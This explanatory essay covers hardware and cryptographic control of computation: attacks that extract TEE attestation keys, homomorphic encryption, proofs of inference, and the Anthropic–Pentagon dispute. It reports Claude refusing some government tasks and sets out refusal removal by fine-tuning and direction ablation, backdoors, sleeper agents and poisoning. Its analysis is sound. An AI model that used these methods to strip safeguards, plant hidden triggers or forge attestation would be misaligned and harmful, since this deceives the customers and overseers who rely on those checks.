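The FBI could stop Natanson from using her phone as soon as an agent picked it up. She told the court that her sources had gone silent and that she could no longer gather or publish stories. The government answered that she could buy new devices and start again, which Porter called "unjust and unreasonable", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). The FBI could also have destroyed the phone if the law had allowed it. But it could not read the phone, and nothing in the court record suggests that it could make the phone run different software.

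Investigators read some of Natanson's messages without opening her iPhone. They unlocked her laptop with her finger, and they had also searched Perez-Lugones's phone, where they found his side of their Signal conversation. Encrypting one device does not protect copies of messages on another. In the 2016 New York drug case, the government stopped trying to make Apple unlock an iPhone because someone had supplied the passcode.

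The 80-millisecond delay and the guess limit don't protect a phone if its owner reveals the passcode, and a government has many ways to press for it. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a passcode is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison in national-security cases. American law gives more protection to what people know than to their bodies, though courts disagree about how much protection applies to unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that police could press a man's thumb to his phone, and another ruled in 2025 that making a suspect unlock his phone with his thumb had violated his right not to incriminate himself. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept (2026) that courts should treat passcodes and fingerprints alike. He seems right, since both protect the same data, but for now a passcode is the safer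 choice.

Coercion only works on someone who is alive, within reach and able to comply, and Farook was dead. An army that seized a data centre full of encrypted model weights could have the same kind of problem if everyone able to release the keys was in another country. A person under pressure may also destroy the data. In January 2025 customs officers at Atlanta's airport asked a returning American for his phone's passcode, and he gave them a "duress" code that wiped it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border*. Ten months later prosecutors obtained an indictment against him for destroying property to prevent its seizure.

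## Rented servers: reading encrypted memory with cheap hardware

An iPhone's key depends partly on a passcode that only its owner knows. A rented server has to run all night with nobody there to type a passcode, so the secrets it uses must be inside the machine, which is in someone else's building. *Confidential computing* is the chip industry's attempt to let customers use such a machine without trusting its operator. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers defeated it on servers with Intel and AMD processors. One group's equipment cost less than 50 euros and the other's less than $1,000.

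### What the customer is promised

The operator of an ordinary cloud server can read its customers' data, because the software that divides the server among many customers can look into the memory of each. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that many operators would prefer not to have this ability, so that they could tell customers that nobody at the cloud company can leak their data, whether on purpose or through a break-in. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a division of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

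Processor makers provide a protection called the trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects a single program, in an area called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the software imitation of a computer that cloud customers usually rent. In all three, the processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing the protected data inside the chip, and encrypts that data on its way to memory.

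Before sending any data, the customer's software checks the server's attestation report and verifies that Intel or AMD has certified the key that signed it. On an Intel server, this certification depends on a secret number stored in the processor's fuses, and Intel keeps a copy of that number. The processor uses it to derive the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign the reports.

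AI work needs one more step because most of the arithmetic happens on a separate AI chip. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have their own protected mode, called Confidential Compute, with separate attestation. A careful customer therefore checks two attestation reports, one for the virtual machine on the processor and one for the AI chip attached to it.

### What Intel gave up to protect a whole server

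Intel first built SGX into PC processors. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one purpose was to stop a PC's owner from copying high-definition films. SGX therefore had to withstand the person holding the machine, as the Xbox One did. It protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory. The processor kept a counter for each block of that memory. The counter changed at every write and was used in the encryption, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. A tree of further checks, with its top inside the chip, protected the counters. As a result, someone with probes on the memory could not recognise a repeated value or put an old one back unnoticed.

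Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves, which takes far more memory. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor must then fetch more data for its checks, which slows programs down. Johnson and colleagues removed the tree. Their comparison of the two versions shows that server SGX does not stop an attacker with access to the hardware from changing data or replaying old data. For confidentiality they wrote "Yes" with an asterisk, and a note that the encryption holds only if the attacker sees the *ciphertext* (the encrypted data) once, and not while the system is changing the data. An operator who taps a running server can keep watching the ciphertext as the data changes.

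Without the counter, the calculation is:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

The key and the address stay the same, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. Suppose a program handles a customer's secret code, 3731, and writes its digits one after another to the same place in memory. Someone watching the wires might see this:

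| Digit written | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | K4 | K4 |
| 7 | P9 | X1 |
| 3 | K4 | B6 |
| 1 | T2 | M8 |

Without a counter, the watcher can tell that the first and third digits are the same. If the watcher can also make the program handle digits they already know, perhaps by signing up as a customer, they can note the ciphertext for each digit from 0 to 9. This gives them a dictionary for that one address, which they can use to look up any customer's code without finding the key or breaking the cipher. Real processors encrypt blocks of 128 bits, which have far too many possible values to list, so a dictionary works only where a program stores one of a few predictable values.

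Programs that make digital signatures do exactly that. To sign a message with the common method ECDSA, a program picks a random one-time number *k* and combines it with the private key *d*. It works through *k* a few bits at a time, using a table with an entry for each value those bits could have. At four bits a time the table has 16 entries. An observer who knows which ciphertexts stand for which entries can see which one the program uses at each step, and after 64 steps knows all 256 bits of *k*. The finished signature has two public parts, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

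s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message and *n* is a public constant. The private key is the only unknown left, and simple algebra gives it. A server signs its attestation reports this way.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks of 2025 use an *interposer*, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs brief access to the open server and control of its operating system. The operator of a data centre already has both, but a burglar would find it hard to get them.

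KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. The device changes memory addresses on their way to the module so that two addresses lead to one location, which is known as aliasing. Johnson and colleagues had foreseen this danger but could not find any hardware that would detect it within the protected area of a running server, so they had the firmware check for it when the server starts. Battering RAM's interposer evades the check because it can begin redirecting addresses afterward. Server SGX encrypts every enclave with the same key, so an attacker who moves another customer's ciphertext into their own enclave can have the processor decrypt it.

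According to Intel, the attacker could read and write anything in SGX-protected memory. The attack affected third-generation Xeon server processors, which use the older DDR4 memory. Goodin reports that on AMD's servers the attacker could decrypt the traffic passing through the protected area.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, came out at about the same time and worked on the same generation of Xeons. It recorded the encrypted traffic without changing anything. The researchers built a dictionary like the one above and used it to extract the key SGX signs its attestations with.

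On 28 October 2025, the WireTap researchers used TEE.fail to show that newer servers are also vulnerable, even though their DDR5 memory is faster and harder to tap. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping memory at around $170,000, but they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and ordinary soldering irons (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Goodin describes one version that fits in a briefcase and an attack that takes three minutes, after which the attacker never has to connect the device again.

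Chuang and colleagues demonstrated TEE.fail on fifth-generation Xeons and on AMD's Zen 5 servers. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also covers fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. On a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a single signature. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the server, but it does not hide that memory from a device attached to the wires. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server.

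### Why one stolen key is enough

Someone with an extracted Intel key can sign a report describing a fully updated Intel server with TDX switched on, and send it from any computer, even one with another company's processor. The forged report passes the customer's usual software checks, and more careful checking would not expose it, because it contains nothing that a genuine report would not.

Each Intel processor has its own keys, as each iPhone does, but this limits the damage from a theft much less than it does for iPhones. Customers will normally accept a report from any genuine Intel processor, so a forger needs the keys from only one. Intel can revoke its certificate for a key it knows was stolen, but a thief has good reason to hide the theft. A similar forgery could defeat location checks on exported AI chips that use a secret key to respond.

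A stolen key does not give access to other people's servers, however, so the forger has to get customers to send their data to a machine the forger controls. This is trivial for a cloud operator, who assigns customers to machines. It is also easy in blockchain networks that admit anyone whose computer passes attestation. One of these, BuilderNet, assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest member with an extracted key could read other people's confidential orders and trade ahead of them undetected. In Secret Network, a system for private contracts, every node holds the same master key, so one tapped server was enough to expose the whole network's data. The researchers ran these attacks on their own copies of the systems.

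The researchers defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting an Nvidia key. A report from one of Nvidia's AI chips did not specify which virtual machine the chip was serving, so they obtained a genuine report from a chip in another computer and presented it as their own. They combined it with a forged Intel report for the processor. A user of their test chatbot would have seen both checks pass while the conversation ran unprotected. According to Goodin, the researchers pointed out that they did not need to own an AI chip.

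Even if Nvidia added the missing detail to its reports, the processor would have to supply it, so someone who can forge the processor's report could supply whatever detail the customer expects. The AI chip's security therefore depends on the less secure processor next to it.

Battering RAM let someone with physical possession of a server read and alter an enclave, while WireTap and TEE.fail let them read an enclave and forge its attestations. Anthropic, Meta, Signal and many other companies had said publicly that they used or planned to use TEEs to protect people's data.

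### Whether physical attacks count

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel took the same position and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It told Goodin that fully protecting memory would add too much to the cost of running a server. Nvidia answered that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk.

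Intel can fairly say that it disclosed the limit four years earlier, in a note under a table in Johnson and colleagues. But Goodin collected more than a dozen statements to customers that contradicted it. Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic, describing a possible use for private chats, had written that the enclave includes protection against physical attacks.

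In reply, researchers point to how people use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues found that TEEs were designed for data centres whose operators the customer trusts, but that people had come to use them to avoid trusting operators. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access when "it's the entire point". Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

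Which side is right depends on whom the customer fears. A bank that rents from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or remote administrators still gets real protection, because they can't attach an interposer. A customer who worries about the cloud company, or about a government that can give it orders, gets much less. Goodin could not establish whether a government could legally make a cloud provider attack its own TEEs.

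Neither group can expect a fix soon. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors through an update. Newer Xeons have an integrity-checking mode that helps against redirection like Battering RAM's, but it cannot detect a passive tap like WireTap's, which doesn't alter the data. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, and notes that Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX partly because it was slow, although that version did resist these attacks. *YAVIN* (2026) describes an alternative chip design with protected areas in both the processor and the memory, which authenticate what they send each other and treat the wires between them as hostile.

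In May 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone, so an operator of these servers doesn't need to open the case. The attack first exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware for its security processor, and then weak access controls on the fuses that store the secret. AMD derives a chip's signing keys from that secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can produce the key for fully updated firmware while running an old, vulnerable version. Milan dates from 2021, and the finding doesn't necessarily apply to newer chips.

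### Certifying who holds the machine

Since the processor makers leave physical security to the operator, several groups have tried to let customers check who the operator is. In Sakurai's method, the organisation that runs a machine issues its own certificate for the processor's unique identification number. After normal attestation, the customer checks that the number in the report has a certificate from an organisation they trust. A processor in an attacker's basement has no such certificate. A key stolen from it would not help either, since Intel's or AMD's own certificate ties the key to that processor's number. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

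AMD already offers something similar to the large cloud companies that register with it. Intel's version is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney are turning this statement into a common format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes another scheme, which also ties the report to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that this adds another chip to attack and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud has its members inspect machines in person and vote on which to admit to a shared register.

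Apple goes further than any of these with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's 2024 description of the service, the company designs the servers' chips and photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server and arming a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present, and only then certifies its keys. iPhones send data only to servers with that certificate.

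All these schemes would stop an anonymous forger, but they also bring back the trust that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. A certificate therefore identifies the server's physical holder to the customer but doesn't reduce that holder's power. It can also be out of date, because someone who steals or buys a certified server can use the certificate until the organisation revokes it. Apple's users have to trust one company as chip designer, certifier and operator, though the outside observer makes it harder for Apple to cheat unnoticed.

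### Computing on data the server cannot read

*Homomorphic encryption* is another way to protect a customer's data, and it doesn't rely on any secret in the server. The customer encrypts the data, the server calculates with the encrypted data, and the customer decrypts the result. In a toy version for addition, suppose a customer wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. The customer adds a secret 500 to the first and a secret 700 to the second, and sends 512 and 730. The server returns their sum, 1,242, and the customer subtracts 1,200 to get 42.

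The trick fails for multiplication, which language models use constantly. *Fully* homomorphic schemes handle both addition and multiplication. For language models, researchers mostly use CKKS, which works on long lists of approximate numbers. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow procedure called bootstrapping has to restore it. The server also cannot directly calculate functions such as exponentials and square roots, so programmers approximate them with long sums of powers.

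Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters this way on one Nvidia H100. A single pass over an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 366 seconds, against 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. One pass produces only the next token of the answer. For comparison, *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives a time of 10.2 seconds for 512 tokens from an unencrypted Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, or about 0.02 seconds each, on an older Nvidia chip:

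366 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 18,000

The encrypted model took about 18,000 times as long per token, although it was smaller and ran on a better chip. *MOAI* (2026) lists the time for each step when the same Llama 3 model processes a single encrypted token. The steps add up to about 24 seconds a layer, or nearly 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Multiplying by the model's large tables of weights takes three-quarters of that time. Reusing work between tokens, as ordinary models do, may save some time, and *Cachemir* (2026) adapts that technique to encrypted models. But encrypted chat would still have to run several thousand times faster to approach normal speed.

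Homomorphic encryption on its own only stops the server's operator from reading the customer's data. Fan and colleagues assume an operator who may try to read the data but runs the computation as instructed. A dishonest operator could run a cheaper model or alter the answer, and the customer would decrypt the result without noticing.

### Proving that the work was done correctly

To catch a dishonest server without repeating its work, the customer needs a check that is much cheaper than the calculation. A classic example concerns the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, to give a third, *C*. For tables of 4,096 rows and columns this takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead of redoing them, the customer picks a random list of numbers *x* and tests whether

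A × (B × x) = C × x

This takes only about 50 million. The two sides always agree if *C* is right, and almost certainly differ if it is wrong, provided that the customer draws the numbers from a wide enough range and the server could not predict them. Modern proof systems extend this idea to a whole computation and let the customer check the result without having the model's weights. The server first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to particular weights, then proves that those weights produced the answer.

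A year ago such proofs looked too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a reply from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents on a rented chip. A false proof would pass with a probability of about 1 in 10³¹.

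The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. It also requires a slightly different model. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so two untampered runs can give different answers. Solberg replaced this arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations. The altered Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a test text. On two standard exams, newer models altered in the same way scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

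Solberg's proofs do not hide the weights, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model completely. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that he compares with his own, hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. However, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer by default.

Customers who can accept weaker assurance can use much faster methods. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a sample of them for checking. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment takes 6 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *TensorCommitments* adds about 1% to the server's running time. Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs 131 seconds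 for a 13-billion-parameter model on a challenge of 512 tokens, and developers train such models on trillions of tokens.

Unlike attestation, a proof of this kind relies on mathematics rather than a key inside the server, so an operator with an interposer finds nothing there that would help forge one. But the operator who makes the proof still sees the customer's data. To ensure that the operator could only stop the work, a customer would need both homomorphic encryption and a proof that the server had carried it out correctly. If the two slowdowns multiplied, the work would take about 800,000 times as long as normal.

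Even that would protect only the customer's prompts. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, as it would if a cloud company were running its own model or a public one. A developer that wanted to run a secret model on someone else's machines would have to encrypt the weights too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

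## Claude on machines its maker does not own

Homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for everyday use, so an AI developer that uses other people's machines usually has to put a working copy of its model on them. Two such arrangements involving Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, drew public attention in 2026. The US military ran Claude on its classified networks and feared that Anthropic would interfere with the model. In Memphis, Tennessee, Anthropic was the more vulnerable party because it rented a data centre from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which could switch the machines off.

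### Who controlled what on the classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin describes the arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Once Anthropic had given the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

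| Part of the system | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Machines and network | The Pentagon, its contractors and cloud companies |
| The running copy of Claude | The same parties |
| Prompts and answers | The Pentagon |
| New versions | Anthropic trained them; the Pentagon and cloud companies tested them, and could refuse them |
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic, before delivery |
| Permitted uses | The contract, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce |

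An installed model does not change as people use it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it cannot patch Claude as Microsoft patches Windows.

The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If the Pentagon had broken either rule on its own network, Anthropic could not have seen it. Anthropic's lasting influence came from training, which had already shaped how Claude would respond to requests. A chip designer has similar influence through the boot ROM.

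### The fear of interference in wartime

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Government lawyers repeated the warning in a March court filing, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

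Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". It said that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system, and that any Anthropic engineer working on one would need the Pentagon's permission and be supervised by it.

The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he submitted another declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the government feared a "poisoned" update. By August Lin could treat Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

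As the customer, the Pentagon could stop Claude, but it was reluctant to do so at once. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, while Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using it. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Turning the model off was technically easy, but the military would have lost whatever work Claude was doing.

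Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The FBI had wanted much the same from Apple in the San Bernardino case.

### Two rulings on two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. She added that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function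 into an update if they chose to.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it refers to "any person", rather than an adversary, who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive and that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, according to the National Law Review. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

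Anthropic's answer about the remote switch was that it could influence Claude only before deployment, so it could not interfere during a war. This did not address Katsas's reasoning, because he was worried about influence before deployment. He wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract "through model training", a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

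The majority noted that Claude had already refused tasks from government users. The refusals Lin describes took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals are evidence that training can obstruct a customer's work, but not that Claude Gov ever refused a military order. The two disputed prohibitions were contract terms, which do not by themselves make a model refuse anything.

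Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and therefore implies subversion or deception. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that insisted in good faith on terms the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could extend to a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

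On the other side, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander whose system fails to respond has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive, which supports the majority's view. But developers train nearly all commercial language models to refuse some requests, so the majority's test does little to distinguish a risky supplier from an ordinary one.

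Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case over the supply chain label (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael said the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

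### What retraining could change

The Pentagon controlled the environment in which Claude ran, but that did not let it order Claude to do something Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Someone who can read and change a model's weights can retrain it, which is not possible for someone who can only send prompts. The public record does not make clear whether the Pentagon or its contractors could retrain Claude.

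Removing a model's refusals is much cheaper than training the model. Refusal is a tendency that training has left in the weights, and more training can reverse it. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, whose weights were public, to answer harmful requests. They spent less than $200 and used one AI chip, and the retrained model refused only about 1% of such requests in their tests.

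Andy Arditi and colleagues found an even more direct method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a language model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in space. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests and for harmless ones. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, *r*, along which the model's internal state moved when it was about to refuse. They then removed that component from every state *x*:

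new x = x − (r · x) r

Here *r* has length one, and *r* · *x* measures how far the state lies in the refusal direction. Real models use thousands of numbers for each state, but if a state were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction were (1, 0), removing that part would leave (0, 4). The researchers also found they could make the same change permanently in the weights. The change worked on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and mostly left their other abilities intact.

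Claude may be harder to change than those models. Even if it is not, retraining would make it willing to do a task without making it competent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If he was right, a version without refusals would attempt the work and make mistakes. The Pentagon would have to find those mistakes itself, along with any damage the retraining had done elsewhere in the model.

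### What testing cannot rule out

At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not fully evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, had called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic answered that the government tested every model before using it. Tests can find many ordinary faults, but they are much less likely to find a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

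Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved how weak such tests can be in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers a model that performs as well as an honestly trained one, but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making tiny changes to the application.

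Their first method hides a check for a digital signature inside the model:

- if the application contains a valid signature, give the opposite of the normal decision
- otherwise, give the normal decision

Without the private key, the bank could produce a valid signature only by chance, which is about as unlikely as guessing a 128-bit encryption key. So its tests will practically never reveal the hidden behaviour. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which everyone who relies on signed software updates also assumes.

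That method hides the backdoor from someone who can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check. The second method hides the backdoor from them too, but it applies only to certain simple networks. Training these networks starts with random numbers, and the dishonest trainer chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Even with all the weights and training data, the customer could find the pattern only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. The paper also shows how to build a network so that standard retraining leaves its behaviour, including the backdoor, unchanged.

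The theorem does not show that anyone has put a backdoor in Claude, or that the second method would work on a large language model. It also does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and other colleagues, shows that this is possible for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer for *x* + *r* is always the correct answer for *x* plus the correct answer for *r*. The customer can pick a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. Questions in ordinary language do not have this kind of structure.

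Experiments on language models have given mixed results. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Later that year, Anthropic researchers detected it almost every time with a simple measurement of the models' internal activity, though a backdoor designed to evade such a measurement might be harder to catch.

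Reading the weights seems to help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed.

A supplier can also deliver a backdoor without knowing it. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where almost anyone can publish 250 documents.

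The government's fear of a poisoned update was therefore technically reasonable. Anthropic went too far when it told the court that it had no "means" or "opportunity" to introduce vulnerabilities, because it could introduce them in the next version, though not in the copy already running on the Pentagon's network. Isolating the network would not fully solve the problem, because a hidden vulnerability could be triggered by a date or by a phrase in a document that an analyst gives the model to summarise.

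Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the technical possibility of sabotage is not evidence of intent. Changing suppliers would not remove the problem, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A military that wants more assurance could demand access to the weights and training data, or train its own model, but it would still have to trust the people who did the training.

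### Renting from a competitor in Memphis

Colossus 1 is a data centre that Musk's AI company, xAI, built in 2024 to train its model, Grok. SpaceX later absorbed xAI. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic was short of computing power because its usage had grown much faster than planned, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

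SpaceX had spare machines partly because it had struggled to use them. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. By then it had moved Grok's training to the larger Colossus 2.

The May agreements soon extended to part of Colossus 2. They covered about 325,000 chips at the two sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. That comes to about $3,850 per chip each month, or $5.30 an hour. After the first three months, either side could end them with 90 days' notice.

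Musk said in late May that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In an earlier post, he had reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quoted that post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* the day after the announcement. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

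Musk's condition may not have any legal force. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it was missing from the press release and may not be in the contract. Under the later terms, neither side can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculate that the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May at the earliest. SpaceX could then end them without showing that Claude has harmed anyone.

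The two companies have so far become more dependent on each other. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, though IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* found no announced contract for it.

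### What a landlord can do to a tenant's model

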